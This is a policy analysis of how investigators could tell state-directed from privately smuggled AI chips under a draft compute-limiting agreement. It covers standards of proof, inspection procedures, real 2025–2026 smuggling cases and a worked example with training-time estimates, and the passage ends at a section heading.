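Even when a state's silence counts against it, that silence is much better evidence that the state failed to prevent a diversion than that it was involved. A diligent government can prove its diligence with logs, so if customs officials withhold their inspection logs for March, the analyst can infer that the logs would not have helped them, and perhaps that nobody inspected anything that month. She can't infer that a ministry ordered the servers, because a government that gave no order would have no document to prove that.

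The ICJ has been cautious even when a state plainly withheld evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Bosnia wanted unredacted minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body that had directed Yugoslavia's army. The court did not order Serbia to produce them and observed that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. Its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that the documents could be expected to shed light on intent and attribution. He had a point, because Bosnia lost on those questions.

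### How sure investigators have to be

Panels say little about their standard of proof, which is how sure an investigator must be before stating a finding. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that it had maintained the "highest achievable standard of proof". This describes the panel's effort but not its certainty, since a panel with poor evidence and no access to the country could honestly write the same. Kapoor cites an author who places panels near the "preponderance of evidence" standard, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. She adds that UN lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, though it is not clear that panels always do. Two sources may be enough to establish that a truck crossed a border, but the rule is less helpful for establishing whether a minister knew about it.

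The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses a clearer standard of proof. Its Investigation and Identification Team named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria when it had "reasonable grounds" for its conclusion. Fact-finders usually take this to mean that reliable information would lead a reasonably careful person to believe something happened. In its first report, the team made a holistic assessment of interviews, laboratory results, munition remnants and expert advice, without requiring any one of them to be conclusive (OPCW, 2020).

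The team's work on the 2018 chlorine attack in Douma is a useful model for cases in which a government will not cooperate. Syria, then under Bashar Assad, did not recognize the team's authority, according to The Journal (2023), and refused it further access to the site. But Syria had publicly accused rebels and emergency workers of bringing in dead bodies to stage the attack, or alternatively suggested that a strike had hit an Islamist chemical weapons factory. The Bangkok Post reports that the investigators pursued these scenarios but could not obtain concrete information to support them. After almost two years of work, OPCW (2023) concluded that Syria's air force was responsible. An analyst whose letters go unanswered can likewise write down the government's best defense, for instance that the servers arrived before the agreement or were stolen, and look for evidence of it.

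Findings on this standard can be specific. In its report on a helicopter chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita, OPCW (2026) identified the airbase the helicopter had left, the force that controlled the base and 35 named people whom the chlorine injured.

The ICJ requires stronger evidence for the most serious accusations. It insisted on "fully conclusive" evidence before it would attribute genocide to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it asked for proof "at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". That standard is still demanding, but the judges evidently thought a failure to prevent genocide could be proved with somewhat weaker evidence than a state's own participation in it.

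### Whether the standard should rise with the consequence

It seems fair to demand more proof before imposing sanctions on a country than before asking it to hire more inspectors. A mistaken request for better controls wastes some money, but mistaken sanctions hurt people who had nothing to do with the servers, and a mistaken air strike may kill them.

Missing a real violation can also do harm. A simple rule from decision theory accounts for both errors. If acting against an innocent state does harm A, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds A/(A + M). For example, if an unnecessary audit does 1 unit of harm and a missed lapse does 4, an audit is justified when that probability exceeds 20 percent. If mistaken sanctions do 4 units of harm and withholding deserved ones does 1, the threshold is 80 percent.

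But the same rule has alarming implications for military force if one accepts that superintelligence could cause human extinction. If a mistaken strike does 50 units of harm and a missed project does 950, the threshold for striking falls to 5 percent, so a government following the rule would bomb a data center even if there were a 95 percent chance that it was not part of such a project.

That conclusion holds only if there is no time to check. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 40 diverted servers with eight H100s each would need about five weeks to reach the draft's limit for illegal training. A request and an inspection could take about a week if the government cooperated, so waiting adds little danger and the threshold for force should stay very high. The danger is greater with larger clusters, and when a government refuses to let anyone in. A refusal doesn't prove what is inside, but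 it removes the safer way of finding out.

The consequence should affect what the Executive Council requires before it acts, but it should not affect how the analyst reads the evidence. If she called the same evidence sufficient when the likely response was training and insufficient when it was sanctions, governments could fairly accuse her of deciding the response first. She should write how sure she is of each fact, and the parties should agree in advance how sure the Council must be for each response. They could adopt a scale like this one:

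| Response | What the evidence must establish | How surely |
|---|---|---|
| A request for information or an inspection | The trace leads to the country | Credible information |
| Training, better controls or extra monitoring | A diversion took place there and the controls had a gap | Reasonable grounds |
| A public finding of failure to prevent | What the government knew or should have known, and what it failed to do | More likely than not |
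| Sanctions or loss of hardware | A serious breach and the government's own part in it | Highly probable |
| Force against a cluster | What the cluster is doing, and that the government cannot or will not stop it | Practically certain |

Without such a scale, a finding that meets one standard of proof can be used where another is required. The OPCW's 2020 report led to the first formal accusation by its secretariat that a member state had broken the ban on using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote. Reasonable grounds were probably enough for the suspension, since it was mild and reversible and Syria had a chance to avoid it,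 but they would not be enough for an embargo on a country's chips.

### The draft agreement's procedure

Under Article XI of the draft agreement, a party that suspects another notifies it and informs the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The draft sets no deadline for answering letters from the technical body's own staff, so an analyst who wants a binding deadline would have to persuade a government to send her questions.

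If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can turn to the Executive Council. The Council can ask the technical body to collect more documents or hold closed technical sessions. It can also approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host government must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. The accuser and the host must both approve the team, which could cause delays if they have not already agreed on a list of inspectors.

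The Council approves inspections by consensus, so an accused member can block them. If American intelligence located hidden servers near Chengdu, China could refuse to approve a visit, as the United States could for a site in Texas. Either could also block an inspection of an ally. The Council would apparently need consensus even to determine that a violation had occurred, since the draft requires it for all "proactive" decisions.

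Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, so no government can veto an inspection of itself. The rule has had little practical effect so far, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

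The draft's rule presumably reflects what the two powers might accept, and each would also have its own intelligence services. Excluding the accused member from the vote wouldn't work with a Council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. A larger Council with the Convention's voting rule would be fairer, although Washington and Beijing might refuse to join on those terms.

Article XII makes the veto more dangerous. It allows any party to take Protective Actions, from cyber operations to military strikes, on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but it needs no prior finding or vote. The Council reviews it afterward, though a Council member that ordered a strike could apparently block any criticism of it. An accused Council member can therefore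 veto an inspection but not an attack. An agreement meant to keep suspicion from leading to war should make inspections harder to block than attacks.

The draft presumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence whenever it is unauthorized and exceeds the training limits, although an undeclared cluster is not by itself evidence of that aim. The presumption would cover a smuggler who trained an oversized translation model on stolen servers, and the country where he did it could face a strike on its territory even if its government did not know about him.

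The draft's milder responses don't separate careless governments from complicit ones either. Once the Council determines that there was a violation, Article XI lets it require extra monitoring, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The article doesn't tie any of these responses to what the government knew or did, so the same ones are available against a country whose customs service missed four servers and one whose army hid them.

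There is a fair argument for giving the Council some discretion, because a fixed scale could constrain it in an emergency. But two rival powers are likely to see carelessness in their friends and complicity in their opponents. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves room for judgment and still has steps. Its members can first ask a government to put things right, then suspend its rights if it does not, and recommend collective measures where serious damage may result. A careless government can therefore fix the problem before it is punished, and a complicit one usually exposes itself by failing to do so.

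### Evidence the accused government cannot see

Some of the best information about a hidden cluster would come from intelligence services, which rarely want to reveal how they got it. The accused government then cannot challenge the source, and the analyst may be unable to as well.

The safest way to use a tip is to decide where to look. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. If a tip leads inspectors to the servers, the analyst can base her finding on serial numbers and photographs without mentioning the tip.

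When no inspection is possible, an investigator can follow the North Korea panel's practice of attributing intelligence to an unnamed member state and adding what the panel itself could confirm. One state had detected heat at a North Korean plutonium laboratory, and the panel saw smoke from the associated heating plant in satellite images. At Kangson, a suspected enrichment site, the panel saw vehicles but wrote that it could not confirm the building's purpose. This shows readers how much depends on the secret source. Two intelligence services may not be independent sources, because one may have got its information from the other.

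The accused government also needs enough detail to answer the accusation. The analyst could tell it that she has information about 40 servers reaching a certain industrial park between March and May, without revealing whether the information came from a wiretap or a warehouse worker. If even that would expose the source, the information should not count toward a finding against the government.

An independent reviewer could help in the remaining cases. The Security Council has an Ombudsperson who examines petitions from people on its Al-Qaida sanctions list, can question the governments that supplied the information, and recommends whether to remove a name. Only a unanimous sanctions committee or the Council can overrule a recommendation to remove one. A similar reviewer for chip cases could read the secret file, put the accused government's likely objections to the service that supplied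 the file, and tell the Executive Council whether the evidence supports the claim.

The draft agreement would make it hard to collect such a file on either of the two main powers. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If a Dutch company's employee reported that a Chinese ministry was hiding servers, the report would go to Beijing. The draft also includes a promise to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a report with the name removed can still reveal who wrote it if only three people had access to the building. The parties could fix this with an exception for information about the recipient's own conduct.

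## Findings that separate a government from a smuggling network

Once a government has answered the analyst's letters or let the deadlines pass, she has to choose one of four conclusions about it. In the table, "state direction" covers both a state body that acquires or hides the chips itself and officials who get someone else to do it.

| Conclusion | The least evidence it needs | What falls short |
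|---|---|---|
| No breach | An explanation she has checked, such as that the chips moved before the agreement applied, or that smugglers got past adequate controls and the government acted once it knew | A denial, or a search that inspectors could not finish |
| Failure to prevent | A diversion under the agreement, and a specific measure that the government could reasonably have taken and did not | The chips' presence in the country |
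| Toleration | Proof that officials with the power to intervene knew of the diversion, had time to act and did not | Signs that they ought to have known |
| State direction | A state body's own purchase, transport or concealment of the chips, or official instructions or control over this consignment | State ownership, state funding, or a benefit to the state |

A finding of no breach needs evidence, just as the other findings do. If customs withheld its logs and the analyst has no other source, she cannot conclude whether there was a breach, and her report should give the trace and list the records she could not obtain. Otherwise the government can present the lack of evidence as proof of its innocence, as Emirati officials did with the Sudan panel's report.

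Each conclusion applies to only one government. A case involving the same 40 servers might result in a finding of no breach for the country that exported them, failure to prevent for a country they passed through, and state direction for the country where inspectors found them.

Signed orders seldom turn up, so most of the evidence will be indicators, meaning facts that are more likely under one conclusion than under another. Almost all of them also have an innocent explanation. The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 provide examples.

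### State buyers, public tenders and state money

Use of the chips by a state body is the indicator closest to state direction. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a contract to supply four Nvidia A100 chips to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry. The supplier was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate, and was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

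An army unit would be a clearer case because it is undoubtedly a state organ. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data vendor WireScreen. He reports that China's armed forces kept acquiring A100s, H100s and similar chips for years, within a network of 374 companies.

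The four A100s may have entered China lawfully. The United States restricted that model only in October 2022, so a dealer could have imported them before then and resold them inside the country. This explanation would not work for a B300, which Nvidia released long after the restrictions began.

The analyst needs the serial numbers on the delivery note to connect the institute's purchase to the chips in her trace, because a contract gives only a model and a quantity. Someone then has to check whether those chips are in the institute's racks.

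A tender is weaker evidence of a purchase than an awarded contract, because the buyer has not yet chosen a supplier. The C4ADS fact sheet gives four examples of procurement and marks which ones had been awarded. Shanghai Maritime University was still seeking a supplier for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Two of the awarded contracts, for networking equipment at a Peking University medical center and a facial recognition server at Minzu University, don't name an AI accelerator. Of the four, only the ministry institute's contract documents a purchase of restricted accelerators, so most of the 56 chips that C4ADS counted must come from other contracts.

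*Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Both universities do defense research.

The publication of these notices is also an indicator, because an institute that prints a restricted model number in a public notice does not expect its own government to punish it. If an agreement forbade the purchase, the notice would prove that the information was on an official website, which points toward toleration. However, the officials who run the website may check prices and procedures but not chip models. C4ADS found that buyers often include Nvidia chips in large orders covering many products and vendors. It describes this as a problem for American regulators,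 but a clerk in Beijing could overlook the chips just as easily.

The analyst can send the notice to the government. If the contract then goes ahead, she no longer has to argue about what officials might have read.

Public notices would probably become scarcer once an agreement made the purchases illegal, and some buyers are already hard to identify. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, official procurement data hide the names of some purchasers, which generally means the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organization. A hidden name is therefore a stronger hint of state involvement than a published one, but the analyst can't attribute a purchase to a buyer she can't name. The parties could agree to give the monitoring body the unredacted records.

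State funding, like state ownership, is weak evidence of government involvement on its own, because the officials who approve a university's annual grant rarely choose its hardware. It is stronger evidence if the approved budget names the chips, or if an official accepted a price so far above the manufacturer's that it suggests a black market. The grant application and the payment order would show these details, and a public treasury normally keeps both.

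Repeated purchases by one institution also weaken the explanation that a professor acted alone. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) draws on 54 procurement records from seven months and reports that Tsinghua University kept acquiring A100s and H100s. Auditors told to look for such contracts could miss one, but would find it difficult to miss a series.

### Exemptions, land and power

An official exemption comes closer to proving government knowledge than any tender, because an official has to approve it. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China discourages purchases of American AI chips to help domestic makers, mainly Huawei. Citing other reports, it adds that the authorities often turn a blind eye to black-market imports, and that in 2026 they made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

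Turning a blind eye would be toleration, but proving it would require identifying an office and a shipment that the office knew about. Beijing's exceptions are official acts, but they may not concern smuggled chips. The United States has licensed some chip sales to China, and a firm might need an exception to buy those chips. An analyst could ask China for the text and quantities of each exception and compare them with the exporting country's licenses. If a company had an exception for 50,000 chips and licenses covered only 30,000, the Chinese government would have to explain where it expected the other 20,000 to come from.

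Approvals for land and electricity can show that officials knew about a site, and perhaps what was in it. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, describes operators in western China who were building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 MW for every 10,000 H100s, these would draw roughly 115 MW. The electricity company would almost certainly notice such loads being connected, and the local government probably would too. If an application also named the processors, whoever approved it would have known what the operator intended to install.

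However, a plan to install a chip doesn't show that anyone bought it. A developer may name the best-known chip to impress investors and later install a Chinese one, and a county official may care only about jobs and grid capacity. US officials reportedly think that China has already smuggled in that many processors and more, but this estimate covers the whole country and doesn't show that any of the chips are in these buildings. An analyst would ask the provincial government for the land and grid approvals and the meter readings, then request a visit to any site whose power consumption did not match the register.

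A buyer's lack of data center power can be as informative as a large supply of it. US prosecutors accuse people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of finding Chinese buyers for restricted servers. According to Engadget, the company sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to OBON, a Bangkok firm supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, and the servers went to China instead. GZERO Media values the servers that the defendants allegedly routed to China at $510 million. Running everything OBON bought would have taken about 100 MW of data center capacity, which it did not have. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation.

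American officials think that Nvidia should have noticed this. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". That is a fair point about a company still raising money and looking for a building, but less so once it has bought $2.5 billion worth of hardware.

It is harder to say what Thailand should have noticed. If the servers went straight to China, Thai customs may never have had a chance to inspect them. If OBON filed no application with a planning office, that office had nothing to compare with the firm's purchases, which appeared in American and Taiwanese records. Neither Engadget nor GZERO Media reports anything that a Thai official did or knew. The allegations would justify asking Thailand for the firm's import declarations, its power applications and details of any state support it received, but would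 not justify any of the three adverse conclusions.

### Megaspeed and the intelligence claims

The suspicion of state involvement is strongest in the Megaspeed case, where almost none of the relevant evidence is public. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put the company and six others on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a license to sell to them. The stated reason, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), was the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove that anyone committed a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

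The espionage claims concern Alice Huang, the company's former chair. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, an article from The New York Times, says US intelligence officials have determined that she gave information to Chinese intelligence officers during an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the spying accusations "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify them.

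Even if the American claim is entirely correct, it establishes only that a Chinese service got information from a businesswoman, not that the service told her company to buy or divert any servers. Intelligence services approach many people who travel and know someone important, and such a person can pass on gossip while running a business for her own profit. To support a finding of state direction, the evidence would have to link the service to the chips, such as a message about a particular consignment, a payment from the service for servers, or proof that the service ended up using them.

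This evidence would have to come from another country's intelligence service or from an insider, because no inspector could collect it in a data center. Here the accuser is also China's main rival. An analyst should therefore report the contact as a government's claim and not use it to support any finding unless she can confirm what the contact was about.

Ownership is easier to examine, but it has not settled the question either. C4ADS could not establish who ultimately owns Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS found a Chinese gaming company owned the firm until 2023, a Chinese businesswoman was briefly its main shareholder, and its present owner is a Singaporean company whose owners are unclear.

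*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed through its Malaysian arm in 2024, with that arm's entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the US was wrong to list it. The loan is evidence that a private technology company had a commercial interest in Megaspeed's servers, which would fit smuggling but would fit an ordinary lease of computing power at least as well.

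Smuggling that continues after a government has notice of it is normally one of the best indicators that the government tolerates it, and Singapore's conduct raises the question of whether this happened there. By June 2025, a US official and the Singaporean police had questioned Alice Huang, and the police had confiscated her passport. According to The Korea Times, Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, let her go and barred her from returning. The Business Times reports that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the following eight months, even though Nvidia had put the company on its own list of blocked customers.

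Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Megaspeed's chips "did not even enter Singapore" and that the company had routed them to other countries. If that is correct, Singapore's customs officers had nothing to seize. The authorities might still have acted against the company, for example by freezing its accounts, if the law allowed this on the evidence they had. So if an agreement were in force, an analyst could reasonably investigate whether Singapore failed to prevent the trade. Nothing in the public record suggests that Singapore directed the trade, and its joint inspection with the Americans is a reason to doubt that it did.

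The same indicator counts against the United States. American authorities opened their investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, but they did not restrict exports to the company until November 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts demanded to know "why this took so long". The delay may have been legitimate, since investigators sometimes let a suspect carry on to gather evidence. An analyst who accepts this explanation from the United States should be ready to accept it from Singapore too, and should ask both governments what they decided and when.

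### Private crime and a government that acts against it

The Taiwanese server case provides the best evidence of a private scheme. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery, and a ninth in a related case over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to Taipei Times (2026). The charges cover more servers than the 50 or so in earlier press reports. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan. These are the prosecutors' allegations, and the courts may not accept all of them.

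Forged papers are a sign of private crime only if they were meant to deceive the smuggler's own government. Much of the alleged deception in Taiwan was aimed at Nvidia and Super Micro. A government that wanted the servers would have had to deceive the two companies as well, so those papers don't help to tell the two explanations apart. The customs papers are more useful. According to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, Taiwanese customs asked for the permit required for strategic high-tech exports when the group tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan, and the exporter's false documents exposed the scheme. Somebody working for the government could presumably have got a genuine permit. (The demand for one also suggests that Taiwan did control these exports, although prosecutors charged other offenses.)

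An intelligence service may deceive its own country's customs to keep an operation secret. The analyst should ask customs for the original declarations and find out who supplied the false details. A forger with access to official stamps or unpublished license numbers may have had help from someone inside the government.

Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports the prosecutors' claim that the two organizers made about $21.2 million after paying for the 74 servers, and that two Super Micro employees received bonuses of roughly $63,000 and $84,000 for the sales. These personal profits also suggest private crime, because a state that organizes a purchase usually has no need to enrich a salesman. However, a government may hire a broker and let him keep his margin. Ruling that out would require bank records that show where the money came from as well as who received it. The prosecutors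 say that the payments came from companies in mainland China, but the reports of the charges don't identify who was behind those companies.

UDN reports that the group's original buyer ran short of money, so the sellers looked for others. A Super Micro manager then discovered that a colleague was secretly selling servers to China, and allegedly threatened him to get a share to sell himself. People who look for new customers and blackmail one another are probably working for profit. A state institute could still have been the final buyer, because it can buy on the black market from people who don't know whom they are supplying. The charges are therefore good evidence that Taiwan's government was not involved, but they provide very little evidence about whether China's was.

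Taiwan's response supports the same conclusion about its government. Customs stopped the final shipment, and prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants. An analyst would still ask why 74 servers had left before customs demanded a permit for the remaining 56. She should also check whether prosecutors avoided charging somebody important, since a government can prosecute a few brokers to protect an official.

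The question of whether officials had interfered in an investigation arose in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia, whose own inquiry found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion, had asked Taiwanese officials for help. Prosecutors replied that no official had contacted them about the case, according to World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*. Their statement is evidence against interference, but they would be reluctant to admit to it. The court file would be better evidence, particularly if it shows that investigators traced the money wherever it led.

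A seizure is much stronger evidence that a government was not behind the smuggling if the government returns the chips or lets inspectors count them. A ministry short of computing power might be tempted to keep 56 servers. The monitoring body should ask for a list of serial numbers on the day of the seizure and check the servers against it later. If China returned some of the other 74 servers, that would be about the best available sign that its government had not ordered them.

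### Why one government sends mixed signals

China discourages imports of American chips but exempts three large companies, and an institute under its industry ministry buys four A100s. The official policy may be a pretense, but one would also expect this pattern from an ordinary government. Officials who want to build up Huawei have a reason to keep American chips out, while the head of an institute has a project to finish and a local official wants a new data center. Each can act without knowing what the others are doing.

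US agencies can also appear to be working against each other. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to Chinese buyers while the Justice Department was prosecuting people for smuggling more advanced chips. In November 2026, the treasury secretary publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed. An outside observer would reach opposite conclusions about whether the United States wanted its chips in China depending on whether they saw only the sales approvals or only the indictments.

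Mixed signals affect the four conclusions differently. They hardly matter for state direction, because a state organ's purchase is the state's act even if another organ has banned it. They matter a great deal for toleration, because the officials who knew must also have had the power to act. A procurement office that published a tender may have known about the chips but had no authority over them, while the office that enforced the ban may have had the authority but not known about the chips. If no rule required the procurement office to inform the enforcement office, failure to prevent is the more accurate finding.

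A ban can also be a cover. To tell confusion from pretense, the analyst can check whether the government has enforced the ban against its own interests or those of its friends. A government that has canceled its own institute's contract, fined a state-owned company or turned down a politically connected importer has shown that it takes the ban seriously. If years have passed without a seizure and the list of exempt companies keeps growing, the ban is weak evidence of any effort to prevent diversion.

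She can also tell the government about the contradiction and see how it responds. Suppose she informs a foreign ministry that one of its country's institutes has bought 40 undeclared servers. If the government declares the servers, hands them over and disciplines the director, the purchase is still the state's act, but she can report that the central authorities corrected it. If the tender disappears from the website and the servers stay where they are, the government has sided with the institute. She should therefore save a copy of the tender notice before she writes to the ministry.

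### What the analyst could not learn without access

Much of this evidence is in places outsiders can't enter. Two 2026 papers on verification are a good guide to what current tools could supply without that access, although neither is about state responsibility.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check exported chips. They consider on-site inspections effective but invasive, and give equally high marks to a less invasive method that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers in known places. This method has little value while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, and a chip that its holder has disconnected would not respond. Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to use a tool that checks where their chips are, so location evidence may soon be more common. Such evidence would show that a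 server was in the wrong city, but not who had sent it there.

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the point at which hidden sites become undetectable. Satellites can observe a state without its permission. In tests that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classifies satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. If the 115,000 processors in western China were spread evenly over 36 sites, each site would have about 3,200 processors and use about 3 MW, so satellites might miss many of the sites. Aircraft can capture more detail, but the government can refuse them entry to its airspace. Getting electricity records requires a utility's cooperation, and a steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

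The table shows how far these tools would get an analyst with the questions that separate a government from a smuggler.

| Question | What she could learn without the state's consent | What would need its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Its approximate location, if it is running and answers | Confirmation from the serial number on the hardware |
| Is there an undeclared site? | Probably yes or no above 10 MW, rarely below | Overflights, electricity records, a visit |
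| Did a public body buy the chips? | What published tenders and contracts disclose | Delivery records and a check of the racks |
| Who is behind the company? | What public filings disclose | Company books and bank records |
| Does the state still hold what it seized? | Almost nothing | A count of the seized servers |
| Did officials know? | When she or another government warned them, and how they replied | Customs logs, internal reports, interviews |
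| Did officials give the order? | Only what leaks or intelligence services reveal | Purchasing files, correspondence, interviews |

A monitoring body could ask the customs service to send back a randomly chosen chip from the seized servers at short notice, a method Avellar and Grunewald propose for companies. If the service really had 56 servers in a storeroom, it could comply within days.

Even with access, inspectors could be deceived. In the American case against people affiliated with Super Micro, the defendants allegedly prepared sham equipment for an inspection, and one allegedly posed as an employee of a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them and to test that the machines work. At a state institute, inspectors should also record which officials were present. If a ministry's representative vouched for equipment that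 turned out to be fake, that would be an indicator against the government, unless the representative had also been deceived.

Koopmanschap and Barten state that they did not model how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. Findings that a government failed to prevent smuggling, or tolerated it, depend on that verification. To judge enforcement, an inspector would have to know, for example, how many crates customs opened and who read a warning about smuggling. That information is in government offices rather than data centers, and a right to count chips does not include a right to read a ministry's letters. To base findings of state direction on better evidence than a rival's intelligence, the parties would have to open some purchasing files and let inspectors question officials. Governments may find this harder to accept than a visit to a server room.

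## A worked case: 74 diverted servers

Suppose the draft agreement is in its third year when a landlord in State C, whose tenant has stopped paying rent, lets the monitoring body's inspectors into a building. They find 74 undeclared servers with eight H100s each, 592 chips in all. Their serial numbers lead back to a private distributor in State B, the last documented custodian. Both states are parties to the agreement.

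The number 74 comes from the Taiwanese prosecution of 2026. Everything else about the case is invented, including every date and probability, except the estimates of training time, which are based on published figures. The real servers held newer B300 chips. According to AP, 50 of them reached China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The invented servers travel together, so the analyst has only one set of shipping papers to examine.

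| Invented date | Invented event |
|---|---|
| January 15 | State B's inspectors make their yearly count of the distributor's stock |
| March 1 | B files a register that lists the 74 servers in the distributor's warehouse |
| March 3 | A state-funded institute in State C advertises for 600 H100s |
| March 11 | The distributor counts its stock, which is the last record of the servers in B |
| March 31 | The landlord in C logs the delivery of 74 crates |
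| April 30 | C files a register that omits the building |
| May 30 | B files its next register, which still lists the servers in the warehouse |
| June 9 | Inspectors find the servers in C |
| June 10 | The analyst questions B, and B sends C a formal notice under Article XI |
| June 14 | B answers the analyst |
| June 15 | C's five days to answer B run out |
| June 17 | C refuses an inspection that the Executive Council called for the day before |

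The inspectors read the serial numbers electronically as well as from the labels, because labels can be removed. In the American case involving Super Micro employees, smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media. The match with B's register of March 1 also shows that the servers crossed the border while the agreement was in force, so C can't claim that they belong to the old stock.

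### How long the servers would need

According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would need two years (730.7 days) to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The 74 servers have 37 times as many chips, so if performance rises in proportion, they would reach the limit in about 20 days (730.7 ÷ 37).

That is probably too fast for a smuggler. Scher and colleagues call their speed assumptions realistic but optimistic, and two published training runs imply a slower pace.

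One is a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that its main training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). That stage took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. That is 40,704 chip-days, or 69 days for 592 chips. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 1.06×10²⁴ operations, so the 592 chips would reach the draft's limit in about 65 days.

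The other is a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training at 6.74×10²⁴ operations and around 6 million chip-hours, on chips of the H100's generation. At that rate, 592 chips would need about 63 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the chip-hours exclude failures and downtime. With overheads included, the paper estimates that the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which raises the figure for 592 chips to about 92 days.

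| Basis for the estimate | Days for 592 chips to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' assumptions | 20 |
| *Apertus*, without downtime | 63 |
| *Olmo 3*, with crashes and restarts | 65 |
| *Apertus*, with overheads | 92 |

Both teams had professional engineers and purpose-built clusters. A smuggler with second-hand servers and ordinary network cables might do worse than any of these figures.

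The servers had been in State C for 70 days when the inspectors arrived. That was enough time for three prohibited runs under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one at the pace of *Olmo 3*, or none if the tenant worked at the slowest pace. The inspectors can't tell from the racks which estimate applies. They need the disks, the network layout and the electricity bills, which is why a second visit matters so much.

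A party updates its register every 90 days. On the fastest estimate, somebody could finish four prohibited runs between two filings, and on three of the four estimates they could finish at least one. The register can therefore reveal missing servers, but not reliably in time to stop a run. The five-day deadline for answering a formal notice is much more likely to be fast enough, because five days is only a quarter of even a 20-day run, but the deadline starts only after somebody has noticed the diversion. The parties could shorten that delay by making dealers report their stock every week, since dealers' stock is easier to move than a working data center.

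### State B

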